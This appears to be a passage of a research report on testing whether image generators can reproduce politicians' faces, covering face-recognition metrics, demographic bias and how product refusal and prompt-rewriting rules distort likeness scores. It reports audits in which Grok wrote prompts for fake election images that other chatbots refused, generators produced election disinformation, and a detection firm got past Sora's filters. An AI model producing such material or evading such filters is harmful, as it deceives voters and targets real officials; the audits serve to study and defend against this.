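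A vision-language model can be good at other tasks and still be poor at recognizing faces. In *HumanVideo-MME* (2025), a set of questions about videos of people, two Qwen models scored about 95% or more on multiple-choice questions about intentions and causes, but only 43% and 50% on face recognition. *HumanVideo-MME* suggests that the models may have seen too few pictures of celebrities in training.

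Some vision-language models do much better. Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2026), in *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, used GPT-4o to find the leading candidates, who included Scholz, in Instagram posts and stories from Germany's 2021 election campaign. It achieved an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) and outperformed FaceNet512, a specialised face-recognition model. The version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so vision-language models could already identify well-known politicians in real images by then. However, campaign posts can contain party colours, slogans and names that a model could use as clues. Using them is legitimate when identifying someone in a real image, but it is a flaw in a likeness test, because a generator can get the flag and the lectern right and the face wrong.

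Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mandela-Bench*, provide the best evidence that a vision-language model can name someone without recognising their face. They replaced the faces of public figures in famous photographs with synthetic ones, leaving the rest of each scene intact. Face-recognition software confirmed that the new faces did not resemble the old ones. They then asked 36 vision-language models who was in each picture. Six models named the original person in at least half of their answers, and the worst did so in 72.7%. Since the original face was gone, the name must have come from what the model had learned about the photograph.

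Difficulty telling the faces apart is only part of the reason. The researchers also showed the models the original and replacement faces on their own and asked whether each was the named person. Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model released in 2026, told the two apart in 55 of 119 cases. When it saw the whole photograph in those 55 cases, it still named the person who had been replaced in 30.9% of its answers and judged the picture authentic 63.6% of the time. The model seems to have given more weight to the familiar scene than to a difference in the face that it could detect.

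These results do not apply directly to the G7 test. Molmo was not among the 36 models, and a newly generated portrait does not copy one particular famous photograph, so the judge may have memorized less that is relevant to it. But pictures of world leaders have a standard look, and the G7 question included the leader's name. The results from Bao and colleagues make it plausible that some of Molmo's "yes" answers for Kishida and Scholz were responses to the setting, but we cannot tell from them how many.

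### What a better protocol would need

The most important improvement would be to test the judge on generated pictures. For each generator, people who know the politician's face would label a sample of pictures as good or failed likenesses, and the tester would compare the judge's answers with these labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind and using the results to decide which kind needs more. A tester who did this for each leader could report J along with the corrected rate and its confidence interval, and could explain leaving out any leader the judge cannot recognise.

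The pictures of other people should include politicians who resemble the leaders in age, appearance and dress, because a judge that can distinguish Scholz from a teenage footballer may still confuse him with another German minister. Generated faces of strangers would also be useful, such as those Alper and colleagues obtained from slightly altered names.

Suppose Molmo's answer to "Is Olaf Scholz in this picture?" is "yes" for 84% of the pictures generated from his name. A simple control would be to ask the same question about pictures generated from the names of other German politicians. A "yes" rate of 5% for those pictures would suggest that the judge is responding to Scholz's face, while a rate of 70% would suggest that it is responding to a general type of man. This control needs no human labels and would have required almost no extra work from the researchers.

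The tester should also remove clues from the setting, most simply by cropping each picture to the face. Bao and colleagues tried something similar with famous photographs into which they had inserted a person who could not have been there. They cropped out the familiar composition but kept the inserted person and a caption naming the event. Twenty-one models usually recognised the scenes and could detect at least some of the forgeries. All of them correctly identified more of the inserted people in the cropped pictures than in the full photographs with the same caption. But cropping can also make a model more likely to call any picture fake, so the judge's error rates have to be measured on cropped pictures too.

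The wording of the question matters for a similar reason. An open question, such as "Who is this?", doesn't suggest an answer, but the judge will miss good likenesses of people it cannot name. Asking it to choose between several similar-looking politicians or "none of them" would be a reasonable compromise. Using several judges would help if they make different mistakes, though models trained on similar pictures may well make the same ones.

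Another approach, used in *EMoE* (2025), estimates a generator's lack of knowledge from disagreement between its internal components, before the picture is finished. The estimates agreed with measures of how well pictures matched ordinary captions, but this falls well short of measuring whether a particular face is correct. The method also requires access to the generator's internals. Face embeddings test likeness more directly, because the tester supplies photographs of the politician and the software does not have to link a name to a face.

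## Measuring likeness with face recognition

Face-recognition software compares only the faces in two pictures, so a flag or a lectern has little effect on its result. It produces a number whose meaning depends on the software, the photograph and the person in it, even though a number looks more objective than a vision-language model's "yes".

### From a face to a number

The software finds the face, locates landmarks such as the eyes, and rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points lie in standard positions. A neural network then turns the cropped face into an embedding. ArcFace, which most of the studies below use, produces a list of 512 numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

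cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

where a·b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. If the software first scales every embedding to length 1, the similarity is simply a·b.

Training brings embeddings of the same person closer together than embeddings of different people. Brown and Russell (2026) point out in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* that it does not fix any absolute distances, so a similarity of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance that two pictures show the same person.

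To interpret a similarity score, a tester needs to know the scores that real photographs get. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a paper on replacing one person's face with another's, used ArcFace to compare 500 photographs with other photographs. The average similarity was 0.73 for photographs of the same person and 0.01 for photographs of different people.

Generated faces often score between what is typical for two photographs of the same person and what is typical for photographs of two different people. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the threshold study, the celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew best scored only about 0.5, below the lowest average for real photographs of one person, 0.56. *MYSTIQUE* used an image generator to turn people in photographs into somebody else, of a different sex and age but with the same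 pose, lighting and skin tone. The new faces still had an average similarity of 0.39 to the originals, even though the sex had changed in 15 of the 16 pairs that the researchers inspected. A score near 0.4 can therefore come from a fairly good likeness or from a different person photographed in the same way.

### Why the cut-off is a choice

A tester who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off t and count any similarity of at least t as a match. Two kinds of error then depend on t:

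false match rate = share of pairs of different people with similarity ≥ t

false non-match rate = share of pairs of the same person with similarity < t

Raising the cut-off t produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches. The best cut-off depends on which error is worse for the purpose. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from the US standards institute's tests of face recognition, sets each algorithm's cut-off to allow 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons for one table and 1 in 100,000 for another. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) used four cut-offs for each algorithm, with false match rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000.

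Researchers who measure generated or degraded faces use similarly varied cut-offs. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), which compared people with ArcFace at recognising blurry faces, used 0.356, which gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged face images, used 0.6 with ArcFace and called it conventional. Verma and colleagues used 0.46 with a related model. A generated portrait that scored 0.4 would count as a match under the lowest cut-off but not the other two. The average altered face in *MYSTIQUE* would also pass the lowest cut-off.

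Copying a cut-off from another paper is risky even if the software is the same. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods for altering photographs so that face recognition fails on them. Nine used cut-offs copied from earlier work, and no paper in the chain explained where the values came from. The cut-offs were supposed to allow 1% false matches. They allowed roughly that when the software aligned and cropped each face, but between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole photographs. Most of the papers had used whole photographs or loose crops.

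The false match rate also depends on which strangers are compared. As with Molmo, photographs of random people make the test too easy, because a failed likeness usually resembles the politician more than a random person does. A tester who set the cut-off using random pairs would therefore accept too many failed likenesses. NIST also measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which is closer to comparing a failed likeness with the politician.

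### Reference similarity

The *NAMESAKES* study avoids a cut-off by using the similarity itself. If a generator makes k pictures from a name, the reference similarity is

s_ref = (1/k) Σᵢ eᵢ·e_ref

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th generated face, e_ref is the embedding of a real photograph, and both have length 1. Alper and colleagues used ArcFace and the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. The photographs came from Wikipedia. The researchers excluded a name if the software failed to find a face in any of its four pictures, which left at least 1,215 of the 1,269 public figures for the analysis of likeness.

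The average score is suitable for testing whether a generator has learned a face, but less suitable for assessing deepfake risk. Suppose four pictures of one minister each score 0.3, while four of another score 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0. Both ministers have a reference similarity of 0.3, but only the second has pictures that might fool someone who knows her face. A forger can make a hundred pictures and keep the best one, so a tester should report the highest scores along with the average.

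Comparing a generated face with a single photograph is also unreliable. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) found that face-similarity scores rise when the generated face has the same pose or gaze as the reference photograph, and it recommends averaging scores over other photographs of the person. That paper studied generators that receive the reference photograph as input. The effect should be smaller for generators given only a name, but a politician's official portrait may appear many times in the training data, and a generator that reproduces its pose would score somewhat higher when compared with that portrait.

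Face recognition can also count a good likeness as a failure. Alper and colleagues do not account for people whose appearance has changed greatly, or for people who share a name. "Michael Jordan" is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher, so an excellent picture of the player would count as a failure if the reference photograph showed the researcher.

### Two scores that need no photograph

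Alper and colleagues wanted to detect a learned face without a photograph of the person, because an auditor may not have one and a private individual may not want to upload one. Working without a photograph matters less for national politicians, whose photographs are easy to find, than for candidates in a village election.

For comparison, they replaced every part of each public figure's name with the most similarly spelled alternative from Wikipedia with the same first letter, so "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes". None of the new names belonged to anyone on their list of about 190,000 public figures.

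They then defined two scores. Dispersion measures how much the faces generated from one name differ from each other:

δ = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

where ē is the average of the k embeddings. If the generator knows the person, it should draw roughly the same face each time, and δ should be low.

Because every embedding has length 1, δ equals 1 − ‖ē‖². If c is the mean similarity between two different pictures from the set, then ‖ē‖² = (1 + (k − 1)c)/k, and therefore

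δ = (k − 1)(1 − c)/k

With four pictures, the dispersion is 3(1 − c)/4, where c is the mean similarity between the faces. A mean similarity of 0.6 gives a dispersion of 0.30, and a mean similarity of 0.2 gives 0.60. In a check on SDXL-Base, the altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58, which corresponds to a mean similarity of about 0.23. The faces of two real strangers have an average similarity of about 0.01, so even the faces that a generator invents for one name resemble each other more than strangers do.

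Centroid similarity compares a name with other names:

s_cen = max ê·ê′

where ê is ē scaled to length 1, and the maximum is over the corresponding averages ê′ for other names in the dataset. A learned face should belong to one name only, whereas unfamiliar names often share an average face, so a high s_cen suggests an invented one.

Suppose that, for each of two names, pictures of the same name have a mean similarity of c, and pictures of different names have a mean similarity of b. With four pictures per name, the similarity of the two averages is 4b/(1 + 3c). If the generator has learned neither person's face and draws the same general type for both, b and c might both be 0.2, which gives 0.50. If it has learned both faces well, c might be 0.6 and b only 0.05, which gives 0.07. Actual scores will usually be higher, because s_cen uses the closest match among about a thousand names.

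### How well the two scores work

The researchers tested how well the scores predicted reference similarity and how well they separated real names from altered ones. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in reference similarity that the scores account for, and AUC measures how well they separate the names. "Famous" means above the dataset's median number of Wikipedia page views.

| Generator | R², dispersion only | R², centroid similarity only | R², both | AUC, all names | AUC, famous names |
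|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

These are strong results for a method that never uses the photograph of the person being tested. Even a perfect method could not have reached an AUC close to 1 for all names, because the generators had not learned to depict many of the obscure people. The method does better on the famous half for the same reason.

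The scores are still too imprecise to settle whether a generator can depict a particular politician. With an R² of 0.58, the typical error in predicting someone's reference similarity is about 65% of the error from guessing the average for everyone. With an R² of 0.33, it is about 82%. Alper and colleagues advise against treating the result for a single name as conclusive.

Part of the agreement between dispersion and likeness is also arithmetical. Since ‖ē‖ = √(1 − δ), reference similarity can be rewritten as

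s_ref = √(1 − δ) × ê·e_ref

Lowering δ from 0.60 to 0.30 therefore raises s_ref by about a third even if the average face is no closer to the photograph. A stranger's s_ref is so close to zero that this increase cannot make the face count as a likeness, but it probably makes dispersion look somewhat more informative than it is.

The method still needs photographs to predict reference similarity. The researchers had to fit the weights of the two scores separately for each generator, using people whose photographs they had, and anyone testing a new generator would have to do the same. Separating real names from altered ones needs no photographs, but it doesn't directly measure how good a likeness is.

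The results also depend on the face-recognition model. Replacing ArcFace with an older model, FaceNet, reduced the R² for SDXL-Turbo from 0.44 to 0.29 but made little difference for the FLUX models.

### Comparing politicians of different races and sexes

To check reference similarity against human judgement, Alper and colleagues chose 100 celebrities, balanced by demographic group and spread across levels of fame. Nine people rated how closely an SDXL-Base image of each celebrity resembled the real photograph, on a scale from 1 (different person) to 5 (same person). The correlation between their ratings and reference similarity was 0.56.

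The corresponding figure in the threshold study was 0.85. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the threshold study used far more generated pictures and more real photographs of each person, while Alper and colleagues asked participants to rate only a single picture. A larger test would probably match human judgement more closely.

The correlation varied widely between groups:

| Group | Correlation with human ratings |
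|---|---|
| White | 0.74 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.44 |
| Asian | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.47 |

These differences are uncertain. If the 100 celebrities were divided evenly among the four racial groups, each group had about 25, and the 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.04 to 0.66 for Asian celebrities and 0.49 to 0.88 for White ones. The raters may also have been worse at judging some groups' faces. But the pattern fits what is known about face recognition, so scores for Kishida or Meloni are probably less reliable than those for Macron.

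Less reliable scores might be too high or too low, but some face-recognition models also make errors in a consistent direction. According to NIST, an algorithm can generally give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one demographic group than to such pairs from another, for instance because its training data contained too few people from the first group. A generator that draws an invented Japanese man for Kishida could then get a higher score than one that draws an invented Frenchman for Macron, although neither has depicted the real person.

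Brown and Russell used FaceNet and a standard set of face pairs to convert similarity scores into probabilities of a correct match, using one formula for all faces. The formula overestimated the probability for Asian faces and underestimated it for White ones. This suggests that a similarity of 0.3 would be weaker evidence of a good likeness for Kishida than for Macron.

One proposed correction accounts for where a pair of faces lies in the embedding space, but the gains are modest. On the same pairs, with a cut-off that allowed 1 false match in 1,000, ArcFace recognised 61.7% of the true matches without the correction and 64.9% with its best version.

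Choosing a suitable model helps more. Verma and colleagues found in early experiments that FaceNet struggled to tell people in some groups apart, which caused drastic differences in likeness scores between groups. They then compared eight models on 60 celebrities, ten in each of six groups defined by skin colour and sex, and selected one from the InsightFace library that performed more evenly across the groups. The version of ArcFace they tried did worse on this test. Alper and colleagues also used an ArcFace model, but theirs came from InsightFace, so testers should report the exact version as well as the name.

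The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends using one cut-off for everyone and reporting error rates for each group, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). This shows whether error rates differ between groups, but it doesn't make two politicians' scores comparable.

A tester could approximate this by giving each politician a personal scale. The bottom of the scale would be the average similarity between the politician's photograph and pictures generated from altered versions of the name. The top would be the average similarity between real photographs of the politician. In an invented example, Kishida and Macron both score 0.30, and real photographs of each average 0.70. Pictures from altered names average 0.15 for Kishida and 0.03 for Macron. Kishida's score is therefore (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.70 − 0.15), or 27%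 of the way up his scale, and Macron's is 40%.

Comparing two generators on the same politician is safer than comparing two politicians, because most of the bias affects both generators equally. For deepfakes, whether people see a likeness matters more than whether a machine can verify the identity. *AlignFace* (2026) introduces a measure of face similarity that matches human judgement better than general-purpose measures of image similarity do.

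The scores that need no photograph also show a demographic gap. With FLUX.1-dev, they accounted for 44% of the variation in reference similarity among men but only 15% among women. Yet Alper and colleagues found no such gap when they used the scores to separate real names from altered ones, with an AUC of 0.78 for men and 0.79 for women. They do not fully explain the difference, but suggest that biased embeddings may add errors to reference similarity itself, which would make it harder to predict.

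### Why FLUX draws some celebrities less faithfully than SDXL

Alper and colleagues found that FLUX.1 drew celebrities less accurately than SDXL, although it came out a year later and its models have 12 billion parameters, compared with SDXL's 3.5 billion. For the actress Casey Wilson, both SDXL models had a reference similarity above 0.37, while both FLUX models scored below 0.07 and drew a generic woman. Across their examples, SDXL-Base reproduced the most identities.

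The lower R² of the FLUX models in the table above means that dispersion and centroid similarity predict likeness less well for those models. This could happen even if FLUX drew everyone perfectly, so it is not evidence that FLUX depicts public figures less accurately.

A generator can improve in most respects without learning more faces. It can get better at rendering skin and hands and at following long prompts without learning what Casey Wilson looks like. If the developer rewrote the captions or removed names from them, as some users suspect happened with FLUX, a larger network would have no better chance of learning to match her name to her face. Training a model to produce attractive pictures may also make unusual faces look more conventional.

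The settings may have contributed to FLUX's results. To save computing power, Alper and colleagues ran FLUX.1-dev at reduced numerical precision and FLUX.1-schnell with a single step, while SDXL-Base took 20 steps. Their comparison is reasonable for someone with a modest graphics card, but a user with better hardware might get better likenesses from FLUX.

Low variety also makes the FLUX models harder to test without photographs. SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell are both distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps. Alper and colleagues cite evidence that distillation and training for attractive pictures both reduce variety. If a generator gives every unfamiliar man the same square jaw and grey eyes, its four pictures of an unknown councillor might have a mean similarity of 0.6. The dispersion would then be 0.30, as if the generator had learned his face.

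Centroid similarity can expose this mistake. If the generator draws the same man for another unfamiliar name, b is also 0.6, and the similarity between the two averages is about 0.86. This is probably why dispersion alone predicts likeness much worse in the distilled and FLUX models, and why centroid similarity adds more there than for SDXL-Base. But neither score can identify an invented face that the generator produces consistently for only one name. Detecting that error would require comparing the images with a photograph of the councillor.

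FLUX can still depict some celebrities. With FLUX.1-dev, the method separated famous names from altered ones with an AUC of 0.89. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to erase concepts from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tests whether the edited models can still draw other celebrities, which would be pointless if the original models could not. Judged by average likeness, SDXL would be the greater risk for pictures made from names, but the order could be reversed for a particular head of government. An assessor concerned about one politician should therefore test that politician's name in each generator.

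## What products allow: refusal rules and the likeness they hide or reveal

In the comparison of SDXL with FLUX, researchers ran the models themselves, so every name went straight to the generator. In a hosted product, the company's rules also affect the score.

Suppose a tester counts every request that doesn't produce the named person as a failure. The score is then

s = (1 − b) × n × ℓ

where b is the share of requests that the product blocks, n is the share of the remaining prompts that reach the generator with the name still in them, and ℓ is the share of those prompts that produce a recognisable picture. (The formula assumes that a prompt without the name never produces a likeness by chance.) Only ℓ describes what the model can draw. If one product accepts every request but draws the politician recognisably 40% of the time, and another blocks 60% of requests but draws her perfectly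 whenever it accepts one, both score 40%.

A product may delete a public figure's name from a prompt without telling the user. Leaving blocked requests out of the calculation does not remove these prompts, so the tester will conclude that the model has never learned the face.

### Ability and willingness

A model is able to depict someone if it can draw a recognisable picture from the name. A product allows the depiction if the company's rules let the request through. Of the four possible combinations, the two in which the product refuses are much harder to document.

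CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports an October 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University prompted six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Google's Gemini, previously one of the most restrictive products in the Center's tests, had begun to allow realistic images of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Elon Musk, and its model was able to produce them.

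Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Meta AI both accepted a request to depict Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but drew someone who did not look like him. Mamdani had become widely known only that year, probably after most of the training pictures were collected. Neither company's rules prevented a closer likeness.

DALL-E, OpenAI's older image generator, is the best-known example of a product that avoids producing likenesses of public figures. According to the GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI*, it returned a generic middle-aged politician when asked for Donald Trump and drew Barack and Michelle Obama as white. For some names, such as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a message explained that the picture would not specifically depict the person. Other names produced no warning, and whether a warning appeared changed from day to day.

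DALL-E was very probably able to draw Trump and Obama, since the training sets of comparable models contained huge numbers of photographs of them. But its pictures cannot confirm this, because the product's refusal rule hides the evidence of that ability.

A product's rules can also block a likeness that its model could not have produced anyway. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril gives the example of Hannah Neumann, a German candidate in the 2024 European election. DALL·E 3 turned a German prompt about her giving a speech into an English one about "a blonde female politician". Two other generators rarely produced a likeness of any German candidate, so DALL·E 3 probably hadn't learned her face either. A tester would see a generic politician for both Trump and Neumann, but lifting the rule would probably produce a likeness only of Trump.

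### When the name never reaches the generator

The Neumann example comes from an experiment by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. In spring 2024 it wrote four harmless prompts about politicians and ran them in English and German for every German candidate of the main democratic parties. It used DALL·E 3, SDXL and Midjourney 6 and collected 8,700 pictures.

Only 40 pictures could not be generated, which suggests almost no refusals, but few of the rest might have passed for the actual candidate. The team judged likeness by eye rather than calculating a score, but their experiment is still closer to a likeness test than most audits of hosted products. It also covered the obscure politicians whom a G7 test leaves out. Some of the failures had nothing to do with faces or rules, such as the pictures of geese sometimes produced by the name of Alexandra Geese, a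 member of the European Parliament.

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, measured blocking and rewriting systematically. They collected headlines about eight American politicians from high- and low-quality news sites and used GPT-4o to turn 200 of them into descriptions of photographs. They added a reworded copy of each, making 400 prompts, all of which named a politician. They sent all 400 to three services every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024, for a total of 7,200 requests per service.

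OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests and Stability AI 14.8%. StarryAI, a service aimed at artists, blocked none. OpenAI was stricter than its block rate suggests, because it also rewrote every prompt it accepted before passing it to DALL·E 3. Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, and most of those merely described "a man named Vance".

With b = 0.17 and n = 0.01, the formula gives a likeness score below 1%, even if DALL·E 3 could draw all eight politicians perfectly. A tester who saw only the pictures would conclude that the model could draw almost none of them.

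The rewrites kept the rest of each prompt. The average cosine similarity between the original and rewritten texts was at least 0.92 every week, which shows that a general measure of text similarity changes little when a name is removed. Someone who checked only whether the pictures matched the requested scene could easily overlook the politician's absence.

Greene and colleagues recorded whether each service accepted prompts, not whether the faces it produced resembled the people named. A service that accepts every prompt may still draw the wrong person, so their results don't show whether StarryAI can produce a good likeness.

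### How one filter could move a score in October 2024

The study also found that Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October 2024. Two weeks before the presidential election, the company blocked about 255 of 400 prompts, or 64%, up from about 3 of 400 the week before. It blocked 96% of the prompts about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other politicians. The blocking stopped two weeks after the election.

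Suppose the model drew these politicians recognisably in 80% of its pictures throughout. This is an invented figure, but it shows what the filter would have done to a likeness test that counted blocked requests as failures:

| Prompts | Blocked | Likeness score |
|---|---|---|
| All eight politicians, the week before | 0.75% | 79% |
| All eight politicians, after the change | 64% | 29% |
| People on the presidential tickets, after the change | 96% | 3% |

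The model itself may not have changed. Stability AI's service returned a message from its moderation system with each blocked request, so the filter caused the failures. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's moderation policy that would have warned a tester. Someone who ran the test in mid-October would have reached the opposite conclusion about the same product from someone who ran it a week later.

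Small changes in wording also affected whether a prompt was blocked, at least at OpenAI. The company made the same decision about the original and the reworded prompt in 80% of cases. Combined with its overall blocking rate, this implies that when it blocked one version, it blocked the other only about 41% of the time. The paper gives 25%, but that appears to be how often both versions were blocked among pairs where at least one was. A test with a single prompt per politician could therefore make a company seem to protect one politician and not another when the difference was due to phrasing.

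### What the election audits count

Most audits of hosted generators test whether a product will help spread election falsehoods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit, tried 40 prompts about the 2024 US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases.

The tools included in that average differed widely. According to the trade publication Verdict, Midjourney failed in 65% of its runs, while ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every prompt about a candidate. Those blocks are evidence of refusal rules, but they do not show whether the models behind the two products could draw Biden or Trump.

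The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran a newer audit between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of its researchers, discussed the design in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The team started from falsehoods that return at every election, such as rigged voting machines and ballots that appear after the polls close. They asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for images that would make these claims look true. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, and the researchers then tried them on image generators.

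All six generators produced fake election material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes three examples: an invented person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a forged government memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. A generator that had never learned any politician's face could have made all three. The audit tested whether the generators would produce support for a false claim and how convincing the result was, so it cannot replace a likeness test.

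Norden observed that some tools added real officials to pictures when the prompt had not asked for them. A likeness test would not detect this, because it only checks whether a face appears when the user supplies the name.

The Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October 2026. Ahmed and Doyle concluded in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026) that only one of the six companies had made real safety improvements. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two others had made convincing fakes easier to produce and the rest had changed little.

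The changes that Ahmed describes would have affected a likeness score very differently from the risk of deception:

- ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. That makes deception less likely, but a cartoon can still be an excellent likeness.
- Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, although EconoTimes notes that an invisible one remained. A fake without a visible mark is more useful to a forger, but the face in it is the same.
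- Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. A document like this may contain no face at all.

A generator may accept a request and still not produce what the user asked for. When the researchers asked Runway, an image and video service, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. An audit that recorded only whether a picture came back would count this as compliance, along with DALL·E 3's anonymous politicians.

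NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested OpenAI's new image generator in the same month. *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the generator produced images relaying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This seems to contradict the Brennan Center's praise for ChatGPT. The two groups may have tested different versions, but they also requested different kinds of images, and a company can have stricter rules about ballot fraud than about candidates.

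Of the 2026 audits, NewsGuard's is the most relevant to political deepfakes because it dealt with real candidates. However, its 80% figure does not measure likeness. A picture can convey a false claim about a candidate through the setting or a written caption even if the face is poor, and a refusal lowers the percentage even if the model could have drawn the candidate well.

The Tow Center's test mainly compares rules. Grok allowed all 15 public figures and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Sora, OpenAI's video app, showed a person only if the user tagged a "cameo", a likeness the person had chosen to share. The number of figures a product allowed does not measure how well it could draw them, since Grok allowed all 15 but drew the wrong man for Mamdani.

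| Audit | What the main result counts | Can it serve as a likeness score? |
|---|---|---|
| Kayser-Bril, spring 2024 | Pictures returned, with likeness judged by eye | Only roughly, and not for DALL·E 3, which removed names |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024 | Election disinformation produced | No |
| Greene and colleagues, August to November 2024 | Blocked and rewritten prompts | No |
| Tow Center, in CJR, October 2025 | Public figures allowed at a protest | No, though the article notes some failed likenesses |
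| Brennan Center, in Ahmed, February to October 2026 | Convincing false election material | No |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | Images relaying false claims about candidates | No |

### What the companies say about public figures

OpenAI's rules have changed the most visibly. In January 2024 the company announced that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. AlgorithmWatch criticised it for breaking this promise, since DALL·E 3 accepted nearly all of the prompts. The criticism is fair if the promise is read literally, but removing the names from the prompts achieved much of what a refusal would have.

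In 2025 OpenAI loosened its rules when it introduced a new image model in ChatGPT. CJR reported that public figures who did not want to appear in the model's images had to opt out by filling in a form. Joanne Jang, who had led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create. The company kept stricter rules for Sora because it believed highly realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness and deception.

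The audits are consistent with this history. In early 2024 ChatGPT Plus blocked every prompt about candidates from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and in October 2026 OpenAI's generator produced false images of candidates in 80% of NewsGuard's cases. The prompts differed, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a change of rules explains why there was an increase, whatever the older model could draw.

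However, the rules have both loosened and tightened. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT Plus refused to draw ballot-box stuffing in August 2024. The Brennan Center obtained realistic fakes in the spring of 2026, but cartoons that October.

The evidence about the other companies comes mostly from how their products behave:

- **Google** allowed realistic pictures of several public figures after it released a new version of Gemini's image generator in October 2025. Because the model and the rules changed at about the same time, a higher likeness score after that date could reflect either.
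- **xAI** has published instructions for Grok that include a list of prohibited activities. Norden told Hendrix that election disinformation was not on it, and one of Grok's replies to his team made the same point. That sentence later disappeared from the replies, but Grok still wrote the prompts.
- **Meta** refused only one of the Tow Center's 15 figures. Its election plan of February 2026, as EconoTimes describes it, includes labelling AI-generated material that the company detects on its platforms. Labels may limit the damage a picture does, but they don't limit what Meta AI will draw.
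- **Midjourney** refused any prompt containing "Trump" in AlgorithmWatch's experiment. A filter like this also blocks everyone else called Trump, while leaving most other politicians unprotected.

None of these rules states how well a model can draw public figures. Greene and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of people on the presidential tickets in the month before the 2024 election. This shows that many people wanted such pictures, but we can't calculate the blocking rate without knowing how many requests succeeded. The figure also isn't evidence of how well a model can draw the candidates.

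The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported on six large social media platforms in 2026. According to EconoTimes, it found that the companies disclose little about how their AI features work or how they test them, and that outside researchers have little or no access.

A developer could fill much of this gap by measuring likeness without any filters and publishing the result next to the blocking rate. An assessor could then tell whether a product scored low because the model could not produce a good likeness or because a filter blocked it.

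### Whether to test the product or the model

Greene and colleagues argue for testing products because products are what ordinary people use. Most internet users lack the hardware or skill to run and adapt an open-weight model, and earlier research suggests that ordinary users, rather than organised influence campaigns, are the source of most misleading political content on social media. Some organised campaigns also use hosted products, and Greene and colleagues mention Russian and Iranian operations that used OpenAI's tools. Testing DALL·E 3 without its prompt rewriting would have exaggerated how useful the product was to all these users for making political deepfakes in 2024.

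The argument for testing the model itself is that its abilities remain when a product's rules change. Stability AI's strict filter lasted about four weeks, and in October Meta AI produced a document it had refused to make in April. People can also evade filters, as the detection company Reality Defender did with Sora within a day of the app's release.

A developer may not control the rules under which people use its model. StarryAI ran RealVisXL, an adapted version of Stability AI's SDXL, and accepted all 7,200 requests from Greene and colleagues. In the G7 experiment, SDXL usually drew Biden recognisably. RealVisXL may have lost some of that ability, but probably not much. Testing Stability AI's own filter would not have shown what StarryAI's customers could make with the adapted model.

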